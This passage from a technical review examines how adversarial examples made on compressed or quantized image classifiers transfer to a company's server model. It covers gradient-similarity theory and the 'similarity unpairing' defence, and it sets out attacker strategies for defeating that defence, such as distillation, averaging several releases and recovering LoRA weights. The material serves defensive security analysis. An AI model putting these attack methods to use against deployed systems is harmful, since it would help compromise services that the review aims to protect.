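How much a quantized model exposes the large model depends partly on the number of bits. For weights between −1 and 1, 8 bits allow values about 0.008 apart, 4 bits allow only 16 values about 0.13 apart, and one bit allows only two values. Zhao and colleagues found that the success of attacks hardly changed at precisions above 8 bits and fell slightly at 4 bits. They attribute the fall mainly to clipping, in which weights too large for their 4-bit format are all set to the same maximum. Bernhard and colleagues tested only 1 to 4 bits, so their results are weak evidence about the 8-bit models that companies usually put on phones. They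 found that attacks transferred worst when one of the networks had a single bit for each weight and activation. Those networks were also much less accurate, at 79% on CIFAR10 compared with 89% for the full-precision network.

The training procedure probably matters more. Bernhard and colleagues trained their networks in quantized form instead of rounding a finished one, so the quantized networks were not copies of the full-precision network, as Hong's were. The fair comparison is therefore with Hong's fresh ResNet50, which had an RFR of 0.17 for the FGSM attack. Of the FGSM examples that fooled Bernhard's 4-bit CIFAR10 network, 33% also fooled all four of the other networks, including the full-precision one. The measures and architectures differ, but these results suggest that the 4-bit network was of some use as a surrogate.

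Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) compared pruning after training with pruning during training in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*. They used universal perturbations, which are single changes that an attacker adds to every image. When they pruned a finished ResNet18 and then fine-tuned it, perturbations made on the pruned model harmed the original about as much as a white-box attack. They also tested soft filter pruning, which repeatedly sets the network's weakest filters to zero during training, though these filters can become active again later. Perturbations made on that network did only about half as much damage on CIFAR10.

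However, the network pruned during training was 79.5% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the original, so its lower accuracy may explain some of the protection. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a network pruned the same way lost almost no accuracy, but perturbations stopped carrying over to the other models only when the researchers also altered the training images by blending pairs of them or covering part of each one.

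Zhao and colleagues retrained their compressed CIFAR10 networks for 300 epochs, and the attacks still carried over. This agrees with Hong's fine-tuning experiment in showing that a network that starts from the original's weights remains a good surrogate even after long retraining. Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks made on heavily pruned networks remained effective against the original, but their account is inconsistent on whether pruning more weights makes such attacks stronger or weaker.

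A company that publishes a small model needs to know whether attacks developed on it also work on the large one. Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, tested the opposite direction. They removed 10% to 50% of the filters from four kinds of network, fine-tuned what remained, and attacked the pruned networks with examples made on the originals. With their most fully reported pruning rule, PGD examples left the originals with 7% to 8% accuracy on CIFAR10 and the pruned networks with 4% to 8%. The shared weaknesses clearly survived pruning, but these figures apply to someone who uses a public large model to attack a small one on a device.

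Attacks can transfer better from a full-precision network to its quantized versions than in the other direction. Matachana and colleagues found that universal perturbations made on a full-precision CIFAR10 network fooled its 2- to 4-bit versions on 67% or more of images, while perturbations made on the quantized networks themselves fooled those same networks on only about 54% to 63%. The likely reason is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become poor guides for an attack although the network is still easy to fool. Attacks from the quantized networks on the original had limited success. An attacker who holds only a coarsely quantized model is therefore at some disadvantage, at least until they work around the masking. Hong and colleagues saw no such disadvantage with 8-bit models.

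A test can miss transfer entirely, depending on which attack it uses. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) rounded trained networks to 16 and 8 bits for use on microcontrollers, then tested them with adversarial examples made on the 32-bit originals. The table gives the rounded networks' accuracy on CIFAR10 under attack, so low numbers mean the attack transferred.

| Attack | 32-bit original | 16-bit version | 8-bit version |
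|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, largest change to any pixel | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, total change | 0.0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |

AutoAttack is a collection of strong attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that will alter the model's answer, and so does the second Carlini-Wagner attack, which measures the size of the change over the whole image. These examples stop just across the boundary between two classes, so a slight shift of the boundary in another network is enough to make them fail. Ravikumar and colleagues also found low transfer between uncompressed networks: only 5.5% of DeepFool examples and 3.9% of default Carlini-Wagner examples transferred between their ResNet18s. When they required the Carlini-Wagner attack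 to fool its own network with high confidence, its transfer rate rose to 83%, but the attack had to change the image more.

Much of the further drop at 8 bits probably comes from rounding the image. Costa and Pinto converted the adversarial images to the precision of each target network. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, DeepFool changed each value by an average of about 0.001, roughly a quarter of one 8-bit level, and rounding would erase most changes of that size. AutoAttack's average change was about three times as large. Ravikumar and colleagues also found that reducing the precision of the input greatly hampers transfer. Hong and colleagues met the same obstacle at Google. Rounding protects a server only against attackers who make very small changes.

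Costa and Pinto blame poor transfer partly on gradient misalignment. They report a cosine of 0.00 between the input gradients of the original and quantized networks on two of their three data sets, even at 16 bits. That is hard to reconcile with their other results. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes a weight, AutoAttack examples transferred almost completely, and on CIFAR10 the PGD results for the 32-bit and 16-bit networks coincided at every attack strength. They had to convert the quantized networks back to 32 bits to calculate gradients, and an error in that step seems more likely than gradients that are actually orthogonal.

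The near-zero cosines that Bernhard and colleagues report are more believable, since their networks had so few bits and went through their own training. Even cosines this low do not rule out a useful surrogate. For a CIFAR10 image, which has 3,072 values, the formulas for P-RGF with ten directions per estimate imply that a surrogate begins to help at a cosine of about 0.02 and that the attack relies on it entirely above about 0.08.

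## Why similar models share weaknesses

When an attacker alters an image to fool the published model, the effect on the large model depends mainly on whether both models are sensitive to the same changes. The most direct way to check this is to compare their input gradients, since each model's gradient shows which small change to the image would increase that model's error fastest.

### What another model's gradient is worth

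Let $g_s$ be the large model's input gradient at an image $x$, and $g_o$ the published model's. For a small change $\delta$, the large model's loss changes almost linearly:

$$L_s(x+\delta) \approx L_s(x) + \delta \cdot g_s$$

The dot product multiplies each pixel's change by the slope of the loss at that pixel and adds up the results. An attacker who has only the published model takes a step of total length $e$ along its gradient, so $\delta = e\,g_o/\|g_o\|$. Substituting this gives

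$$L_s(x+\delta) - L_s(x) \approx e\,\|g_s\|\cos\varphi, \qquad \cos\varphi = \frac{g_o \cdot g_s}{\|g_o\|\,\|g_s\|}$$

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives this derivation. An attacker with the large model's own gradient could raise its loss by $e\|g_s\|$, so the cosine is the fraction of this white-box damage that the attacker can still do with the small model's gradient. The cosine is the only factor that depends on what the company publishes, because the attacker's cap limits $e$ and the large model alone determines $\|g_s\|$.

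Suppose the large model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, its gradient has length 4, and the attacker takes a step of length 0.5. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

- With a cosine of 1, the loss rises by 2.0 and the probability falls to 12%.
- With a cosine of 0.3, the loss rises by 0.6 and the probability falls to 49%. The model may still answer correctly.
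- With a cosine of 0, nothing changes.

An attacker with a cosine of 0.3 could get the same effect as one with a cosine of 1 by taking a step just over three times as long, if the cap allowed it and the slope stayed the same.

A cosine of 0.3, or an angle of 73 degrees, is much closer alignment than chance would give for CIFAR10 images. Two random directions in three dimensions are at least that well aligned about a third of the time, but a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions the cosine between random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 is about 17 times better than a random guess. It is also far above 0.08, the level at which P-RGF stops sampling and relies on the surrogate alone.

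The formula needs a small adjustment when the cap applies to each pixel separately, as it does for FGSM. The attacker then uses only the signs of $g_o$, and the fraction of damage that carries over is

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(g_{o,i})\,g_{s,i}}{\sum_i |g_{s,i}|}$$

This equals 0.3 when the two gradients have the same sign on 65% of the pixels, with each pixel weighted by its effect on the large model.

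Demontis and colleagues checked the theory on small classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. Pairs with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transferred to white-box errors, a measure much like the RFR. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. But the largest neural networks in this test had only two hidden layers of 50 units, so it is weak evidence about modern image models.

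### Three measures of similarity

Hong and colleagues tested whether similarity predicts vulnerability in deep networks. They compared each published model with the large one in three places, averaging over 1,000 images:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \cos\big(f_s(x), f_o(x)\big)$$

$$C_{\text{grad}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \cos\big(\nabla_x L(f_s,x,y), \nabla_x L(f_o,x,y)\big)$$

$$C_{\text{act}} = \operatorname{mean}_x \cos\big(z_s(x), z_o(x)\big)$$

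Here $f(x)$ is the list of raw class scores and $z(x)$ is the list of activations in the penultimate layer, just before the model computes those scores. Each measure runs from −1 to 1.

Similarity between the models' input gradients predicted vulnerability best. Quantized and pruned models had the gradients most similar to the large model's and were also the most useful surrogates, while separately trained models of a different design had the least similar gradients. Similarity between outputs is probably less informative because two accurate models give similar answers on ordinary images even if they respond differently to small changes.

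Risk was much lower when gradient similarity was below about 0.3 to 0.4. For these models, the RFR was 0.1 to 0.25 for FGSM and 0.3 to 0.8 for PGD, and query attacks succeeded on 55% to 90% of images. The exact threshold is uncertain because none of the CIFAR10 models compared had an FGSM score between 0.21 and 0.90. A model below the threshold is still not safe to publish, because query attacks that used no surrogate succeeded on far fewer images (28%).

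The surrogate's gradient helps a query attacker least when its cosine similarity with the target model's gradient is zero. A strongly negative cosine is no safer than a positive one, because P-RGF can reverse the surrogate's gradient.

Activations work poorly as a general measure of similarity for two reasons. First, models often have penultimate layers of different sizes, so the cosine between them can't be calculated. MobileNetV2's penultimate layer has 1,024 values, several times as many as those of the CIFAR10 ResNets. Second, even when the sizes match, two networks may learn the same features but store them in a different order. If one network's activations are (9, 1, 0) and the other's are (0, 9, 1), the cosine is only 0.11. But if the final layer's weights are ordered to match, the two networks produce identical outputs and have identical input gradients, so every attack on one works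 on the other.

### Longer training and greater architectural distance

Hong and colleagues ran two controlled tests of what makes a derived model less useful to an attacker. One was the 200-epoch fine-tuning experiment, which lowered the RFR for FGSM from 0.82 to 0.54. They saved the model every ten epochs and found no loss of accuracy in any saved version. An exact copy would have an RFR of 1.00, so the starting figure of 0.82 probably belongs to the first saved model. If so, the first ten epochs lowered the score by 0.18 and the remaining 190 by only 0.28.

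The other test used the once-for-all sub-networks, which share the full network's weights and differ mainly in shape. Hong and colleagues defined the distance between two shapes as the sum of the differences in layers per block, widening factor and filter width. For example, a sub-network with two layers per block, threefold widening and 7×7 filters is at distance 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 from the full network.

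| Layers, widening, filter width | Distance | Accuracy | RFR, FGSM | RFR, PGD | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7 (full network) | 0 | 78.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13 |
| 2, 6, 7 | 2 | 75.0% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 28 |
| 4, 6, 3 | 4 | 77.0% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 22 |
| 2, 3, 7 | 5 | 71.8% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 38 |
| 2, 6, 3 | 6 | 74.0% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 42 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 7 | 75.0% | 0.76 | 0.99 | 40 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 9 | 70.6% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 122 |

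FGSM attacks transfer steadily less often as the distance between the models grows, but most of the rise in queries comes from the smallest sub-network. The researchers acknowledge that this measure of distance is crude, because it treats one layer as equal to one pixel of filter width. Accuracy also falls by up to 7.6 points, so the weaker transfer may partly reflect a worse model.

### Why many steps succeed where one fails

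In both tests, differences that weakened FGSM considerably hardly affected PGD. One reason is that PGD raises the loss by much more than it needs to, whereas FGSM often fails even with the large model's own gradient. Suppose an image changes class when the loss rises by 2, white-box FGSM raises it by 2.5, and white-box PGD raises it by 10. If only 60% of each increase carries over, FGSM raises the loss by 1.5 and fails, while PGD raises it by 6 and still succeeds.

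*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) supports this explanation with measurements of decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible images where a model's answer changes. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the boundary was on average 1.64 units away from an image in the direction of an attack, and a second model's boundary was 0.32 units from the first. The attacks moved images by 5 units, far enough to cross both boundaries, whereas DeepFool examples have no such margin.

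PGD may also gain by recalculating the gradient at each step. Suppose the published model's gradient always has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the large model's, but the rest of it points in a new, unrelated direction each time. Over ten steps of length 1, the shared part adds up to $10 \times 0.3 = 3$. The unrelated parts partly cancel, so their total length is only about $\sqrt{10} \times 0.95 \approx 3$. The combined change then has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the large model's gradient. If the unrelated part never changed direction, the cosine similarity would stay at 0.3. Real networks presumably fall somewhere in between.

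Taking many steps can also make an attack too specific to its surrogate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, note that PGD and similar attacks often transfer poorly. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) attributes this to overfitting and lists newer methods that average or vary the gradients to avoid it. Overfitting did not stop PGD from transferring much better than FGSM in Hong's CIFAR10 experiments, even between separately trained networks. It matters more when the models have less in common. A company also cannot assume that an attacker will use plain PGD rather than one of the newer methods.

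How well an attack transfers also depends on the shape of the surrogate's loss. Demontis and colleagues found that weakly regularised surrogates, which can fit their training data more closely, have irregular losses that vary with the training set. An attack on such a surrogate may settle on a small peak in the loss that the target lacks. Attacks on more strongly regularised surrogates generally transferred better. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) similarly derives a bound that links better transfer to a surrogate loss that changes little near the finished adversarial example.

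### When the cosine is a poor guide

The linear formula assumes that the large model's gradient stays the same throughout the step. The usual way to measure how far this is from true is smoothness. A model is $\beta$-smooth if, for any two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the same label,

$$\|\nabla_x L(x_1,y) - \nabla_x L(x_2,y)\| \le \beta\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

A small $\beta$ means the gradient changes slowly. The linear estimate is wrong by at most $\beta e^2/2$. In the earlier example, with a step of 0.5, a $\beta$ of 16 would allow an error of 2.0, so the loss could rise as much at a cosine of 0 as the linear estimate predicts at a cosine of 1.

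*TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that don't share weaknesses, builds smoothness into formal limits on transfer. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong class, the probability that one change of length at most $e$ fools both models is no more than

$$\frac{\xi_s + \xi_o}{\ell_{\min} - eB\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta e^2}$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_o$ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model has for the wrong class before the attack. $B$ is the greatest length of either model's gradient, and $\bar S$ is the highest cosine between their gradients on any input.

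The single change that most harms both models points midway between their gradients, and the square root is its cosine with each gradient, $\sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}$. This cosine is still 0.71 when the gradients are at right angles, so making identical gradients perpendicular reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71, about 15%. The bound covers every possible change, including ones that only someone with both gradients could find, so it is pessimistic about the risk from an attacker who has only the published model.

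*TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer, which rises with the lowest cosine between the gradients. The upper and lower bounds move closer together as the models become smoother, so similarity predicts transfer better. This helps reconcile *TRS* with the finding by Demontis and colleagues that smoother surrogates are more dangerous. Smoothness helps attacks transfer when the gradients are well aligned, but when they are nearly perpendicular, it helps keep them so across all the inputs an attacker can reach. A company that smoothed its published model without changing the gradient's direction might therefore make attacks easier.

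The bounds are more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting success rates. ResNets and most other image models contain units that output zero for any negative input. The models' gradients jump where those units switch on, so strictly speaking they have no finite $\beta$. The bounds also use the most extreme cosine over all inputs, while Hong and colleagues average over 1,000 unaltered images. A low average does not guarantee a low cosine on the altered images that PGD reaches after its first step. Newer theory has similar limits. The proof in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) covers one gradient step against a target whose gradient changes at a limited rate.

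Two models' decision boundaries can zigzag so that they cross at right angles almost everywhere yet stay very close together. Comparing the models' gradients at single points would then suggest that they have nothing in common, although any large enough change to an input would fool both.

Defences based on gradient similarity need to be tested with many-step attacks, because single-step attacks can make them look stronger than they are. *TRS* compared two groups of CIFAR10 networks, one trained with a penalty only on gradient similarity and the other with penalties on both similarity and roughness. Under FGSM, a single-step attack, with changes capped at 0.02 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the similarity-only group had 56.1% accuracy and the other group 44.2%. Under 50-step PGD with a cap of 0.01, the similarity-only group fell to 0.0%, while the other group had 50.5%. These were white-box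 attacks on whole groups of networks, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer. But an earlier method with a similar cosine penalty also failed to stop attacks from transferring between networks in a group.

### Many shared directions, and weaknesses in the data

A model's loss rises fastest along its gradient, but many other directions also raise it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with a given gradient. For a cosine of 0.3, the limit is 11. The gradients of two published models could therefore be perpendicular to each other while each has a cosine of 0.3 with the large model's gradient.

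The researchers used this result to find different ways to attack a small digit classifier. On average, they found 44 perpendicular directions in which an input could be changed to fool it, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of the 44 fooled the deeper network 89% of the time. Between two convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred, but random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. Removing one shared direction may therefore leave an attacker with others.

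Some shared weaknesses come from the data rather than from any link between the models. Tramèr and colleagues took images of threes and sevens and, without using any model, shifted each one towards the average image of the other digit. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99% to 43% for a simple neural network and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional one. No change to a published model can prevent this kind of attack.

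Zhu and colleagues also explain transfer through the data. They argue that models trained for the same task all perform poorly on images unlike their training data, so an attack that makes an image less typical of its class should fool many of them. They fine-tuned surrogates so that the gradients pointed away from typical images, which raised attack success rates by up to 40%. An attacker could try to fine-tune a published model in the same way before using it to create attacks.

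Accurate models for the same task do not have to share weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on images of threes and sevens, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image. In threes, one pixel was positive and the other negative; in sevens, both had the same sign. The linear classifier could not use this clue and continued to rely on the shape of the digit. The quadratic classifier could multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identified the digit every time. Small changes still fooled each classifier, but the changes that fooled one no longer worked on the other. The clue was artificial, and the researchers left open whether any natural data set has the same property.

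## Fine-tuning the published model to differ from the original

If a published model is dangerous because its input gradients are similar to the large model's, a company can try to make them less similar before release. Hong and colleagues do this with a method they call similarity unpairing, which fine-tunes the published model with an added penalty on its similarity to the large model. The large model does not change, and the company needs no second dataset.

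The penalty comes from work on ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify an input jointly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) penalised the alignment of the members' input gradients so that a single change to an image would be less likely to fool them all. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) then trained one network against a second, frozen one, using nearly the same loss as unpairing, to protect the new network from attacks developed on the frozen one. Unpairing protects the frozen network instead, but the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the same whichever network is being protected.

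### The loss and its second derivative

Let $g_s$ and $g_o$ again be the input gradients of the large and published models. Unpairing adjusts the published model's parameters $\theta_o$ to minimise, on average over the training images,

$$L(f_o, x, y) + \mu \cos\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which keeps the model accurate. The second term is the similarity penalty, weighted by $\mu$. Hong and colleagues also tried replacing $\cos\varphi$ with the similarity of the outputs or the activations.

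Each training step has four parts:

1. The large model processes a batch of images, and backpropagation gives $g_s$ for each one. The large model's parameters are frozen, so $g_s$ is just a fixed list of numbers.
2. The published model processes the same images, and backpropagation gives $g_o$.
3. The training program calculates the loss above.
4. It works out how that loss depends on every parameter of the published model, and adjusts the parameters to lower it.

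The fourth part needs a second differentiation because $g_o$ is already a derivative. It gives the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels, and training has to find out how this slope changes when a parameter changes. In a model that simply computes a score $w \cdot x$, the input gradient points along $w$, so changing a weight turns the gradient directly. In a deep network the chain rule gives

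$$\nabla_{\theta_o}\cos\varphi = \left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x\,\partial\theta_o}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\hat g_s - \hat g_o\cos\varphi}{\|g_o\|}$$

where the hats mark gradients scaled to length 1. The matrix of second derivatives has an entry for every pairing of a pixel value with a parameter. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR10 that is 3,072 times about 23 million, or some 70 billion entries. The software never writes the matrix out. It records the calculation of $g_o$ and runs backpropagation through that record, which gives the product directly. Even so, each step probably takes about three times as long as an ordinary one.

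The formula also shows how strongly the penalty acts at each angle, because $\hat g_s - \hat g_o\cos\varphi$ has length $\sin\varphi$. If the published model starts as an exact copy, the angle is zero and the penalty has no effect until ordinary training has moved the copy slightly. The penalty changes the direction of $g_o$ most when the gradients are at right angles, so nothing makes training stop there, and the loss keeps falling until they point in opposite directions.

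Hong and colleagues fine-tune for 20 epochs, a tenth as many as in the original training. Each step takes three times the normal amount of computation, so fine-tuning takes less than a third of the computation needed to train a new model.

### Results on a full-size model

Hong and colleagues tested the defence on a full-size copy of their CIFAR10 ResNet50 before trying it on compressed models. The full-size copy is a demanding test because, undefended, it is a perfect surrogate. With the penalty on input gradients at a weight of 1.0, the RFR for PGD fell from 1.00 to 0.09, compared with 0.66 for an independently trained ResNet50. The query attack succeeded on only 15% of images, and the published model's accuracy was still 91%. Fine-tuning without a penalty for ten times as long had barely affected PGD, so the extra training alone can't explain the change.

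Penalising similar outputs was much less effective, lowering the RFR for PGD only to about 0.61. One likely reason is that the published model can lower the cosine between its raw scores and the large model's without changing its behaviour. Suppose the large model gives three classes the scores 8, 1 and −3. If the published model subtracts 10 from each, its scores are −2, −9 and −13, and the cosine drops from 1 to 0.10. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they and the input gradients stay the same, and every attack would still transfer to the large model.

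The penalty on activations did not reduce transfer. Training can rescale the activations by different amounts and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, just as two networks can store the same features in a different order. This lowers the cosine similarity but leaves the two models equally easy to fool with the same image. These changes do not affect the input gradient, which depends only on the function the model computes.

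Too large a penalty weight harms both accuracy and security. At a weight of 10, the published model's accuracy fell to 72% and the RFR for PGD went back up to 0.86. Accuracy fell because training can lower the total loss by giving up accuracy for a small change in the cosine. At this weight, turning the gradient from full agreement to full opposition lowers the total loss by 20, while guessing at random among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only about 2.3.

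The return of transfer is harder to explain. Opposed gradients can't be the cause, because an attack made on the published model would then make the large model more confident in the right answer. Perhaps the published model learned unusual gradients only in a small region around each training image. PGD would leave that region after a step or two and then follow gradients that still resembled the original's. Nothing in the loss prevents this, because the penalty acts only on unaltered training images. In *TRS*, penalising only gradient similarity also failed against many-step attacks.

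A company would probably have to search for a suitable penalty weight for each network. Jalwana and colleagues needed weights above 30 to make the gradients nearly perpendicular, which reduced accuracy only slightly. However, they trained their networks from scratch, which gives the penalty much longer to take effect than fine-tuning does. On CIFAR10, their method made a network called VGG-11 67.8% more robust to transferred PGD attacks and 36.7% more robust to FGSM, when the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

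Hong and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with the penalties, and tried combining several penalties. The paper's two tables of results for combined penalties may be swapped. With small penalty weights, the models labelled as fine-tuned look like freshly trained networks, and those labelled as trained from scratch look like fine-tuned copies. It is therefore hard to tell whether fine-tuning or training from scratch benefits more from combining penalties. Training from scratch also takes the full 200 epochs and loses the main practical advantage of unpairing, which is that the company can start from a model it already has.

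### What a 15% success rate means

Although the 15% success rate is lower than the 28% that the same query attack achieves with no surrogate, the company is no safer than if it had published nothing. An attacker who finds that the published model is misleading will discard it and return to the attack that succeeds 28% of the time, or 82% if they can train a ResNet50 on the same data. They might do slightly better than 28% by trying the query attack both with and without the published model on each image, if the two methods succeed on different images. In terms of the two games, unpairing can reduce the added vulnerability to zero but not below it. A combination of penalties that lowered the success rate to 5% would therefore be no more useful than the single penalty, unless it reduced accuracy less or worked better against other attacks.

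The attacker also doesn't need many failures to discover the problem, since a run of cosine estimates near zero from P-RGF would reveal it.

Cheng and colleagues designed P-RGF to ignore a useless surrogate, so in theory a bad surrogate should be no worse than none. The drop to 15% suggests that the attack's estimate of the published model's usefulness was too high on many images, perhaps because curvature in the loss was measured as slope. An attacker could probably bring the success rate back to about 28% by raising the cosine at which the attack stops sampling.

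### If the gradients become opposed

Hong and colleagues did not test the attacks discussed below, so the rest of this section is inferred from their results and related work.

The unpairing loss is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. This is a sensible goal for an ensemble, and Kariyappa and Qureshi call a cosine of −1 ideal because a change that harms one member then helps another. It would be a serious mistake for a published model, because an attacker could make the large model less confident in the correct answer by altering an image so that the published model becomes more confident in it. An attacker who didn't know whether the gradients pointed the same way or opposite ways could upload both versions of each image, which takes one extra attempt.

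A low RFR can't rule out opposed gradients, because opposed and unrelated gradients both make an ordinary PGD attack fail. The query attack, P-RGF, is more informative because it can reverse the surrogate's gradient, so it gains as much from a cosine of −0.3 as from one of 0.3. It would have succeeded on most images if unpairing had produced strongly opposed gradients, or if the gradients had agreed on half the images and been opposed on the other half, which would give an average cosine of zero. It succeeded on only 15% of images, which suggests that the two models' gradients were close to unrelated on most of them.

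The need for accuracy may stop the gradients from pointing in opposite directions. Both models must recognise the same objects, so a change that makes a three look more like a seven should raise the loss of both. The gradients could still become opposed with another network, dataset or penalty weight, so a company using this loss should check the average absolute value of the cosine.

It could also change the loss. Penalising the square of the cosine would remove any gain from going beyond a right angle. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, offer another option. They trained sets of three to eight networks not to share weaknesses, and found that penalising the angle between gradients helped less with more than two networks. They therefore added a penalty on transfer itself. Adapted to a published model, it would be

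$$\max\big(L(f_s,\, x + \epsilon\, g_o,\, y) - L(f_s, x, y),\; 0\big)$$

This measure is how much the large model's loss rises when an attacker moves the image along the published model's gradient. It is zero if the loss stays the same or falls, so opposed gradients score no better than unrelated ones.

### Undoing the fine-tuning

An attacker who holds an unpaired model can keep training it. They can't reverse the penalty, because that would require the large model's input gradients. Fine-tuning on labelled images would drop the penalty, but nothing in the ordinary loss would return the gradients to what they were before it was applied. No one seems to have published a test of this fine-tuning, or of the attacks below, on an unpaired image classifier.

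In the closest experiment, Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, 2023) fine-tuned a surrogate for one epoch to match the predicted probabilities of a separately trained "witness" network. With a ResNet50 surrogate and a smaller ResNet18 witness, the share of ImageNet adversarial examples that fooled another ResNet50 rose from 62% to 88%. The share that fooled a DenseNet121, which has a different design, rose from 51% to 78%. The surrogate's loss also became smoother, with input gradients 43% smaller on ordinary images and 62% smaller on images altered by PGD. If unpairing works partly by making the published model's loss irregular, this fine-tuning could partly undo the unpairing.

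The choice of witness matters, however. When Ma and colleagues aligned the ResNet50 with a vision transformer, a very different kind of image model, the success rate against the other ResNet50 fell by 19 points. They also started with ordinary networks, not unpaired ones. Aligning an unpaired model with an independent witness might only turn a misleading surrogate into an average one, no better than the witness the attacker already has. The attacker could gain more by using the server as the witness, sending it ordinary photographs and training the published model to match the scores it returns. Each photograph would require a query, but none of the queries would look like an attack.

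The fine-tuning method of Zhu and colleagues does not require a witness. An attacker could use it to replace the unusual gradients that unpairing creates with gradients that reflect the data. The large model probably shares these gradients to some extent.

The most worrying evidence comes from Hong and colleagues' own test of unpairing combined with distillation, in which they trained a student network on the outputs of an unpaired model. With this student as the surrogate, the query attack fooled the original large model on 94% of images and needed 414 queries on average. They were looking for a safe way to make a small model, but anyone who has downloaded an unpaired model could do the same distillation. If it works as well for them, they could turn a surrogate that was worse than useless into one better than a freshly trained ResNet50, with which the attack had an 82% success rate and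 needed 864 queries.

This may be because the gradient penalty changes how the published model responds to small changes in an image, while the cross-entropy keeps its answers to ordinary images accurate. Distillation copies the answers, and nothing in the student's training penalises similarity to the large model, so the student may develop the gradients that such answers normally produce. The attacker would need many suitable images but no labels, since the published model supplies its own probabilities. The evidence is a single result on CIFAR10, and the student's design may account for part of it, so a company that relies on unpairing should repeat the test with its own models.

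### Comparing several releases

Old versions of an app remain available after the company updates it, so the simplest attack on an unpaired release is to find a version from before the company adopted the defence. If that version contains an ordinary quantized copy of the model the server still runs, unpairing the new version gives no protection. Hong and colleagues leave the question of successive releases open.

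Suppose instead that the company unpaired every release from the same large model. If each published gradient were exactly perpendicular to the large model's, their average would be too, and the attacker would gain nothing by combining them. In practice, a little similarity is likely to remain. If each release had a cosine of 0.05 with the large model and the rest of each gradient were unrelated to the others, averaging 16 releases would raise the cosine to about 0.2, well above what P-RGF needs, because the unrelated parts would cancel out. The company would therefore give away less by basing each release on the previous unpaired one than by unpairing each from the original.

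*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users (2021)* describes a related experiment in which the defender gives each customer a different copy of a classifier, so that an attack developed on one copy is less likely to work on the others. In the paper's "collusion attack", several customers average the outputs of their copies, attack the average, and keep only the examples that fool every copy they hold. The success rate against another customer's copy rose gradually with the number of colluders. The experiment used DeepFool, whose examples usually transfer poorly, so collusion might have helped more with PGD. The target was also another altered copy, not a shared original, and the defender hadn't used unpairing.

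An attacker could also compare the releases' parameters. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered a model's exact original weights from a few versions that developers had fine-tuned with LoRA. This popular method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices. The correction for a layer with a million weights may have only 16,000 adjustable numbers, and the attack uses that simplicity to separate the corrections from the weights that all the versions share. The researchers demonstrated the attack on an image generator, Stable Diffusion, and a language model, Mistral.

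Ordinary unpairing can change every weight independently, so this attack would not work on it directly. But if a company used LoRA instead to save compute when unpairing several full-size releases, an attacker might be able to recover the large model itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a later test on a file-type classifier, in which the attacker had only one release but could create further unpaired versions from it.

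## Combining the defence with compression, and what it costs

The unpaired full-size copy is a poor surrogate, but it is too big for most phones, so a company still has to compress it. Hong and colleagues tried unpairing a full-size copy and then compressing it, compressing the model and then unpairing the result, and doing both in one training run. The order matters because compression can disrupt the adjustments that unpairing made.

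### Which order suits which method

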